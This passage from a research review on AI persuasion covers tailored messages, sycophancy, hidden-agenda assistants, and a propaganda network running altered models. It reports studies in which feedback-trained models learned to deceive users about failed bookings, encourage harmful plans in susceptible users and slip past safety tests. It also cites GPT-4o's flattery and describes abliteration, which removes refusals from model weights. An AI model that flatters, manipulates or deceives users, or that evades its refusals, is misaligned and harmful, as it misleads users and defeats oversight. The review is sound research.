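The studies may disagree largely because their generic messages differed in strength. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to write a short ad for their generic version. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. A model with those instructions may already find the argument that works best on most people. Tailoring can then make a message worse by replacing that argument with one that merely seems to suit the reader. This would explain why the generic arguments about China did so well.

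The quality of the personal data probably matters too, but more data has not been enough. Matz and colleagues planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but abandoned the idea because it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent appeal to the whole person. A model also has to work out which facts are relevant. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a comment on r/ChangeMyView will change a particular user's mind. The system learns which of the user's old posts to look up and how to summarise them for the discussion, and its developers conclude that effective personalisation needs both skills. It only predicts the effect of existing comments, so it is unclear how much a model could gain by using such profiles to write new comments.

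The difference between conversations and single messages explains less. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring single messages, while tailoring had a small benefit in the conversations in the British experiments. We would expect the opposite, since people in a conversation state their own objections, so a profile should help more with a single message. Hölbling and colleagues found tentative signs that AI performs better relative to human persuaders in conversations than in single messages, but they used only 12 results to estimate the influence of several factors at once. They also did not test whether conversation makes tailoring more useful.

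What the researchers measured matters more. Several of the positive results are ratings of how persuasive a message seems, which are an unreliable guide to behaviour. People may rate a message highly because it suits their taste without changing their opinion or behaviour. When Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one version of a message, people rated the matched version higher, but it did not significantly raise what they would pay or donate. In the second donation experiment, tailored posts received more money, although neither the human writers' nor the AI's tailored posts were rated significantly more persuasive than their generic ones.

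The experiments suggest that telling a model about its reader usually makes its message only slightly more persuasive than a strong generic one. Studies have found larger gains when they used a weak comparison, had a small sample or measured the outcome with a rating. Even half a point could matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but a better model or a better general argument would usually help it more. A message tailored with wrong information about the reader can also be less persuasive than one that isn't tailored at all.

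### Tailoring through the prompt

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers put facts about the reader into the prompt of an unchanged general model. The results provide little evidence about what would happen if someone trained a model's weights on a particular person's messages and then used it to persuade that person.

Hackenburg and Margetts called for tests of fine-tuned models in 2024. The British experiments were partly such a test, because some of their training data included personal information. But those models learned from thousands of people how to use a profile in general, and none was tuned to an individual participant. In the Zurich experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to a whole forum rather than to the person reading the reply.

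Some evidence suggests that training can personalise a model better than a prompt can. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment by Kirk and others in which users preferred answers from models fine-tuned on user preferences to both generic answers and answers personalised through the prompt. However, the users were choosing the answers they liked, and a model that pleases someone may be no better at changing that person's mind.

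A direct test would train one adapter on each participant's own messages and another on a stranger's, then compare the arguments they produce with the best generic argument from the original model. Like false tailoring, the stranger's adapter would show whether any gain depends on knowing the right person. The adapters would be easy to train, since about 75 emails are enough to imitate someone's style. Finding participants would be harder. If the benefit is as small as in the British experiments, the test would need many thousands of people willing to hand over their messages.

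## Personal assistants that adapt to their users and influence them

A campaign to persuade strangers must first get their attention and find out something about them. A personal assistant already has its users' attention and personal information, because they return every day and tell it about their work, health and relationships.

An assistant might influence its user because somebody gave it a hidden aim. It might also do so without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded replies that users liked and some of those replies were manipulative.

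### How training on approval can reward manipulation

Most of the preference methods described so far learn from people who compare answers for a researcher. A company with millions of users can collect feedback more cheaply through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons companies want to train on these ratings: they are free, they track the satisfaction that keeps customers, and they could help a model suit each user better.

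The model talks to users, some of them rate its replies, and training makes the kinds of reply they approved more likely. The updated model then talks to users again, and the process repeats. Nobody checks why a user approved. A reply can earn a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem, but also by hiding a mistake or encouraging something that feels good now and does harm later.

In an invented example, people who have given up drinking ask an assistant whether one glass would matter. Most approve of a candid reply 70% of the time and an encouraging one 10% of the time. A susceptible 2% approve of the candid reply 30% of the time and the encouraging one 90% of the time.

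| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 69.2% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouraging with the susceptible 2%, candid with the rest | 70.4% |

Targeting the susceptible users raises average approval by only 1.2 points, but training can still find it. The reply that earns the most approval, y*, depends on what the model can see in the conversation, c:

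y*(c) = the reply y that maximises Σ P(u | c) · r_u(y)

Here u is a type of user, P(u | c) is the probability that this user belongs to that type, and r_u(y) is how often such users approve of reply y. If the conversation makes it clear that the user is susceptible, only the approval of susceptible users counts in the sum, and encouragement scores 60 points higher. Learning is slower because such users are rare, but the same reply still scores highest with them.

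### Williams and colleagues' simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

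| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | The booking software fails, but the user can't see this | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user is undecided, for instance about trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
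| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model rarely did anything harmful, although it already tended to agree with users' politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights.

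In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Each user had a short background implying either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. When 2% were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so other consistent differences were enough for it to distinguish them.

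The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter missed this discouragement, which still avoided a bad rating.

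Ordinary tests could easily miss a model of this kind. Its scores for flattery and toxic language were often no worse than before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they did not change. Such tests contain few or none of the cues that trigger the harmful replies. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always described harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what determines a reply.

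This is an early result with small models, and the researchers built the susceptibility into the simulated users. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting was especially artificial, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. They did not try the training on real people, which would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

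Williams and colleagues also expect the problem to worsen if each user has a personal adapter. Their model had to learn from thousands of users which cues indicated susceptibility. An adapter trained on one person's ratings would not need those cues, because all its feedback would come from that person.

### What happens when the model can't tell who wants flattery

Few people say that they want reassurance instead of an honest opinion. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the targeting depends on the model being able to see which users want reassurance. They trained adapters for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from zero to half. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000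 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and members vote on who was at fault. Members had blamed the poster in half of these posts.

When the model could not tell which users wanted validation, it became more willing to tell all users that they were in the right. Before training, it said this to 34% of the posters whom Reddit had blamed. That figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, and did not change when training included no such users. The trained model could still distinguish posters whom Reddit had blamed from those it had not about as well as before, but it sided with more of both.

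Asking the model to tell them directly if they were wrong protected posters only a little. The rise was 11 points for blamed posters who asked and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, the result resembled the targeting in the 2024 experiment. The model cleared at least 96% of posters who said they wanted reassurance, whether or not they were in the wrong, and became stricter with the others.

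The formula above accounts for both outcomes. A model that can't distinguish users has to choose the reply with the best average, and a minority can determine that reply if the majority doesn't mind much. Suppose validation-seekers approve of reassurance 60 percentage points more often than criticism, and everyone else approves of it only 10 points less often. Reassuring everyone is then the best choice once the seekers exceed one user in seven. A long memory of its user gives an assistant more information for telling users apart, so adding memory could turn general flattery into flattery aimed at the people who reward it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they used only simulated users in training.

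Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that real people do reward flattery. They first found that 11 widely used models sided with Reddit posters in 51% of cases where the forum had decided against the poster. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. After eight rounds, those who had used the flattering one felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

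That experiment provides evidence for an assumption the simulations had to make, that people can prefer replies that cloud their judgement. However, the researchers deliberately made the chatbot flattering and did not train it on the ratings. They also measured only what participants intended to do, so it is unknown how many would have apologised.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released a model with this fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it gave ChatGPT's users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about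 a day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those the company already used to score answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this was common.

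OpenAI's automatic tests found no problems before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

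The episode is strong evidence that a developer can accidentally release a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people. The evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also reported no sign that the model had picked out susceptible users. The general flattery looks more like what Zhang and colleagues found with hidden wishes.

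OpenAI promised, among other remedies, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose from several personalities. Both remedies raise the question of whether people still like a friendly personality after weeks of use.

### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured the effects of human-AI relationships on 2,028 British adults. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers made five versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking.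 The warmer versions joked, claimed to have had experiences, and expressed feelings and interest in a lasting bond. Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding more of it makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. The vector allows finer adjustment than a prompt, and users can't easily talk the model out of its effect. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions on scales from 0 to 100.

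| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendlier models lost almost two-thirds of their lead in engagingness, about half because participants tired of them and half because participants warmed to the colder models. Sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the friendlier models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a bond that grew throughout the month. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

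Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. Ordinary fluctuations in ratings would put some people in this group anyway, so comparing versions of the model is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, there was one more for every 11.

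A month of conversations with the friendlier models had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Participants found a moderately warm version most attractive, and the warmest one put them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the most attractive level of warmth.

The experiment also tested personalisation. Half the participants had a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, and they rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without access. But access to past conversations did not make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had little effect on attachment. Participants even found relationship-seeking models without any memory more personalised than cold ones. A friendly manner therefore influenced participants far more than information about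 them did, much as personal data added little to a good political argument.

Participants had agreed to daily conversations for a study, and people who seek out a companion may react differently. The comparison between warm and cold models is reliable because the researchers assigned the models at random, but it doesn't show what would have happened to people who used no AI.

Flattery from a model may harm users outside the conversation. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who used a flattering model became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts. Given a choice of styles, most people picked the flattering one because it made them feel understood, rather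 than because its advice was better.

Fine-tuning an assistant to be warm may make its advice worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11.0 points when the user had mentioned a belief.

### An assistant with a hidden agenda

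People who feel attached to an assistant might be easy to win over to a political cause. In 2021, Beth Barnes expected AI companions to gain influence from the many hours they spend with their users. The field experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, mentioned earlier, comes closest to testing this. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to the chatbot that covertly argued about an economic policy, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

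Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about 11 times as far. The better-known figures of 1 and 21 percentage points measure the same effects on a question with two possible answers, where even a nearly undecided person who switches sides counts as a full change. Those figures can't be compared with the points on a 0–100 scale in the British experiments.

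If the researchers measured opinions soon after the open conversation, timing explains some of the gap. But even if the open conversation's effect shrank to about 40% of its initial size within a month, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would still be about four times as large as the covert effect.

Kalla and his colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. An assistant with a hidden agenda therefore faces two obstacles that were absent from the open conversation. It has to wait for the subject to come up, and it has to make its case inconspicuously while answering some other question.

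Covert arguments may still persuade the people who encounter them, despite the small average effect. If only one participant in ten had raised the policy, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those people would produce the same average, and that is almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. The average is still the right measure for an operator who can't choose what users talk about. The experiment did not cover assistants that can choose the subjects themselves, such as one that sends its user a news summary each morning.

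The estimate is also imprecise. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison of any two has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce this, but the true effect could still be zero or several times the estimate. A one-point effect across all of an assistant's users would matter in a close election. Among 10 million people, it would put 100,000 more on the operator's side of a yes-or-no question. The experiment covered a single economic policy for eight weeks, so it doesn't show what an assistant could do over several years, or on a subject its user had no opinion about yet.

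Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues from the lack of visible cases that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts of mass persuasion. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence against hidden agendas, because an assistant that successfully nudged its users would leave few traces for outsiders to find.

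An assistant with a hidden agenda may have more opportunities to influence shopping than politics. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that companies have a growing financial incentive to build commercial influence into conversations with AI. A user who asks an assistant which book to buy already wants a recommendation, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. It also doesn't have to change a settled opinion, only to favor one product over another that the user knows equally little about.

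## CopyCop: a propaganda network that runs its own adapted models

A Russian propaganda network that researchers call CopyCop, or Storm-1516, has very probably used language models on its own servers to write articles since at least early 2025. Propaganda websites need a steady supply of articles, which a small model can write at very little cost. These websites can publish on any subject, whereas an assistant with a hidden agenda has to wait for its user to raise the right one.

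The most detailed account is *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by Recorded Future, a security company that sells information about online threats. By September 2025 the company had traced more than 300 new websites to the network that year. Most pose as local news outlets, such as Silver City News and Capital City Daily. Others pose as political parties, or as a fact-checking organisation that publishes in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The company thinks John Mark Dougan, a US citizen based in Moscow, very likely runs the sites, and that he is backed by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. The network's main aim is to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

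### How firm the evidence about the models is

Some of the articles still contain the model's replies to its operator. In February 2025, a passage on one American-themed site included an offer to rewrite the supplied text as JSON, a format that other software can read, using knowledge up to January 2023. An article on Silver City News in June ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". These replies show that a language model wrote the text, but not which model it was or where it ran, since a commercial service could have produced the same sentences.

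The evidence that the network runs its own models comes mainly from a login page and an interview. In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan hosted a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models on a private server. In an interview with French media that June, Dougan said he used privately hosted models, and the footage showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had also reported that the GRU helped pay for his servers.

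| Claim | Main evidence | How Recorded Future rates it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the articles | Remarks left in the published text | Almost certain |
| The network runs its own uncensored models | Dougan's statements, the login page and the script | Very likely |
| The model is one of two altered versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights | The stated knowledge date and the popularity of the two versions | "Likely" in one place, "potentially" in another |

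Recorded Future's identification of the model is the weakest of these inferences. Dougan had mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model whose training data ended near January 2023, found one with a cutoff of March 2023, and named its two most popular uncensored versions. Models often give the wrong date for their own training data, and an operator can choose an unpopular version or make a new one. Recorded Future also calls the underlying model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another, although both versions it names have "Llama 3" in their titles.

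Recorded Future has a commercial reason to present CopyCop as a serious threat, and its report recommends the company's own products as a defence. But the report lists the network's web addresses, so other researchers can check the connections between them. Clemson University, Microsoft and the French agency VIGINUM, among others, have broadly confirmed the company's earlier findings about the network's aims, targets and infrastructure, but not its choice of model.

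### Were the models trained on Russian state media?

Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a shorter article on the company's website, describes the models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources", but the full report supports only part of this claim. If the claim is true, CopyCop is an example of a political faction adapting a model's weights to its own outlook.

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and said that "we need to train it from the Russian perspective". He admitted that he had asked TASS, the state news agency, for articles with which to fine-tune Western models. Recorded Future gives no evidence that TASS agreed, that anyone carried out the training, or that a model trained this way writes the websites' articles. Judging by the experiments with emails and books, the training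 would have been cheap and technically easy, so it is plausible, though unproven, that the network uses such a model.

The slant of the articles doesn't show whether CopyCop trained its models to favour Russia, because an instruction in the prompt could produce the same slant. Researchers could give the two public versions of Llama the same source articles and compare their output with CopyCop's, but any difference might still come from the prompt.

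There is better evidence that CopyCop used models from which other developers had already removed refusals. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removes it from the model's weights. According to Recorded Future, such changes can make a model worse at following instructions, which may explain the leftover remarks and the operators' trouble getting valid JSON. Carelessness also contributed, since a simple filter could have caught any article that mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff.

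### Rewriting the news for invented newspapers

The models rewrite articles from real news outlets for the network's fictional ones. Each site then has ordinary news, including entertainment and technology, so it looks like a working newspaper when the operators publish a false story on it. When Recorded Future examined 35 websites aimed at Americans, 29 were only republishing news. The other six had carried the network's own stories or attracted mentions on social media.

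The company says on its website that the network publishes thousands of stories a day. If that means 3,000 articles of 600 words, the models have to write about 21 words a second. The laptop that Iofinova and colleagues described wrote about 10 words a second, so three such machines could produce the text, although processing the source articles would take some additional computation. An operation on this scale therefore does not need a large data centre.

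People still seem to do most of the work on the most important stories. Recorded Future thinks the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and sometimes Dougan, prepare the forged documents, fake interviews and deepfake videos. One article used a forged letter to accuse Ukraine's president of paying journalists to criticise Donald Trump. The Silver City News article with the leftover note was one of the network's "exclusives", so a model sometimes helps to word the false stories too. Recorded Future describes no conversations between the models and readers, or articles tailored to individuals.

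The company rates how far the stories spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. CopyCop's stories routinely reach category three, meaning they have spread through several communities on several platforms, and category four, meaning they have reached media outside social networks. They have occasionally reached category five, meaning celebrities have helped spread them. The ratings don't measure whether anyone believed the stories. They also don't show much about what the models contributed, because CopyCop relies on pro-Russian influencers to promote its stories.

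The network's articles may be partly intended to influence AI systems, which Dougan has openly said he wants Russian material to do. If several of the network's sites repeat a claim, a chatbot that searches the web may treat them as independent sources that confirm one another. An article that no person reads could still affect a chatbot's answers in this way. Recorded Future presents this as a risk but does not measure how often it succeeds.

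Running its own models also hides the network from AI companies. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT. It can study these operations because ChatGPT runs on its servers, but it can't see what an operation does with a downloaded model.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

CopyCop's articles are a weaker test of AI persuasion than conversations would be. In British experiments in 2024–2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the comparison with human experts mentioned earlier.

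The participants exchanged typed messages about British policy for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The 19 professional canvassers in one of the experiments had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the topics a week in advance and competed for cash prizes. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with a control group, and the AI systems moved it by 5.9 points more.

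Another experiment restricted the AI's messages to roughly the length and speed of a champion debater's.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
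| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | 0 |

The restriction removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters and reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no further difference between people and AI.

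This is good evidence that volume explains much of the AI's lead. But the researchers changed the length and speed of messages together, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered. The link with claims is a correlation, and other features of long messages may also contribute.

Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might help. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or more arguments may be more likely to include one that suits the listener. If the last explanation is right, it would also help explain why personal data add so little, since choosing the right argument for a listener matters less when a model makes 37 claims.

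The participants were poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). An operator who doesn't care about accuracy would therefore lose little by letting a model invent evidence, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

The AI's advantage extended to donations. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

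Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Why the laboratory lead may not carry over

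The people in these experiments had already agreed to have a conversation, whereas a real canvasser must first persuade somebody to open the door. Tadepalli calls persuading such volunteers "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that they may also hold their opinions less firmly than people who would refuse to take part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that it is difficult to win people's attention, and even harder to change an opinion they already hold.

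Tadepalli cites the American midterm elections of November 2026 as evidence for the argument. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Tadepalli would expect polls to have underestimated the Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

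This is weak evidence about the persuasive power that the experiments measured. Like any other advertisement, one made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. The poll errors had many possible causes, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long exchanges. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns were using the technology mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the figures show how few people took part but not how persuasive the conversations were.

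The evidence from foreign influence operations is mixed. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report rated above category two on the Breakout Scale, and that several faked engagement by having ChatGPT reply to their posts. CopyCop's higher ratings show that an operation using AI can reach a much larger audience. But influencers and forged evidence may explain that reach better than the models' writing does, so the ratings don't refute Tadepalli's main point.

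In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers a broader range of abilities, including deception, building relationships and holding a large audience's attention. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and also objects that how people donate part of a £1 bonus may be a poor guide to how they give away larger sums of their own.

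The objection about donations is reasonable, and the researchers call for tests with higher stakes. But Linch's overall rating is consistent with their results, because a model can be better than a canvasser in a 14-minute exchange of messages and still be worse at finding an audience or winning its trust over months. Linch also argues that experiments might underestimate AI because researchers usually have to follow ethical rules. The accounts in the Zurich experiment, though, invented personal histories, and a malicious operator would be free to do the same.

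The researchers' follow-up survey answers another possible criticism, that participants only said what the experimenters wanted to hear, because this would be hard to reconcile with an effect still detectable months later. But the researchers largely agree with the critics about reach. They warn that differences in reach may matter more than differences in persuasiveness, and that long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that most research on AI persuasion relies on making participants see the messages and ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

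Success at changing opinions may not predict success at changing behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. A campaign that wants people to vote or donate may therefore need a different approach from the one that gave AI its lead in the debates. In the donation experiment, Claude was told to focus on what each gift would achieve.

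In the field experiment by Kalla and his colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. This is the most direct evidence of a gap, because the experiment randomly assigned people to use a chatbot in daily life, whereas the election results and poll errors don't come from random assignment. But the participants already had the chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how hard it would be for a campaign to find them.

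### What it costs to persuade one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to include the cost of finding an audience. Following the political scientist John Zaller, it separates receiving a message from then accepting it. Simon reports that it estimates a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

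The cost of a chatbot campaign depends on four quantities:

cost per persuaded voter = (a / q + m) / p

Here a is the cost of contacting one voter, q is the share of contacted voters who have the conversation, m is the cost of running the model for one conversation, and p is the share of conversations that change the voter's mind.

The following example uses the 1.7% reply rate from the midterms. The other numbers are invented and do not come from Chen and colleagues. A campaign texts a million voters at 3 cents each, and 17,000 reply. Each conversation costs 10 cents in computing, and 4% of them persuade the voter. The campaign therefore spends $31,700 to persuade 680 people, or about $47 each, with $30,000 going to the text messages and only $1,700 to the model.

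| Change to the example | Share of contacted voters who have the conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | $47 |
| Running the model costs nothing | 1.7% | $44 |
| The model persuades twice as many people | 1.7% | $23 |
| Only a fifth of those who reply have a full conversation | 0.34% | $223 |
| Only a tenth of those who reply have a full conversation | 0.17% | $444 |

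The chatbot is cheaper than the $100 alternative only if at least 0.77% of the voters contacted have a proper conversation. In the midterms, the share who replied was above that threshold, but it counts anyone who sent a single annoyed message. The share who stayed for an hour was below it, but that is too strict a measure because conversations in the experiments typically lasted 14 minutes.

Researchers avoid the problem by paying participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues paid £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of someone's time cost £2.80. At the same 4% success rate, a campaign that paid voters to listen would spend £70 for each person it persuaded, plus computing costs. People who accept such an offer may be easier to persuade than those who don't.

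Models have become more persuasive since the 2025 estimate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A higher success rate lowers the cost in proportion, so the 2025 estimate may now be too high. This depends on voters being as willing to talk as the estimate assumed, because a more persuasive model doesn't get more of them to answer the first message.

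The formula also leaves out timing. If most of the effect disappears within months, as it did in the experiments with expert persuaders, a campaign has to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or pay to repeat them. The effects of traditional campaigning also fade, which raises the cost of both methods and does not clearly favour either.

Running a small model on the campaign's own computers would save very little, less than $3 per voter in the example, even if the model cost nothing to run and persuaded as well as the paid service. Training that made the model more persuasive would save more. But for an operation like CopyCop, the main benefit of owning the model is that no AI company can refuse its requests or close its account.

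## Rules and safeguards for adapted models

Most people who adapt a language model depend on other organisations. One company makes the general model, another may host the fine-tuning, and a platform distributes the finished text. Each can set limits, and so can lawmakers. An operator like CopyCop runs altered models on its own servers, outside the control of the maker or a host, so only platforms and the law can still restrain it.

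### Three levels of limits

In 2023, when ChatGPT still offered its users no real personalisation, Kirk and colleagues proposed a way to divide the decisions about it.

| Level | Who decides | Examples | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | Lawmakers; the model's maker must build them in | Terrorist content, threats of violence | Refusal |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The maker, or a company that builds a product on the model | Following a house style; giving several views on legalising cannabis | Possibly a warning, an explanation or an offer of support |
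| Personal preferences | The user | Tone, length, level of detail | None needed |

Nobody can override a decision made at a higher level. A user could make their assistant rude or sarcastic, but couldn't make it produce terrorist propaganda.

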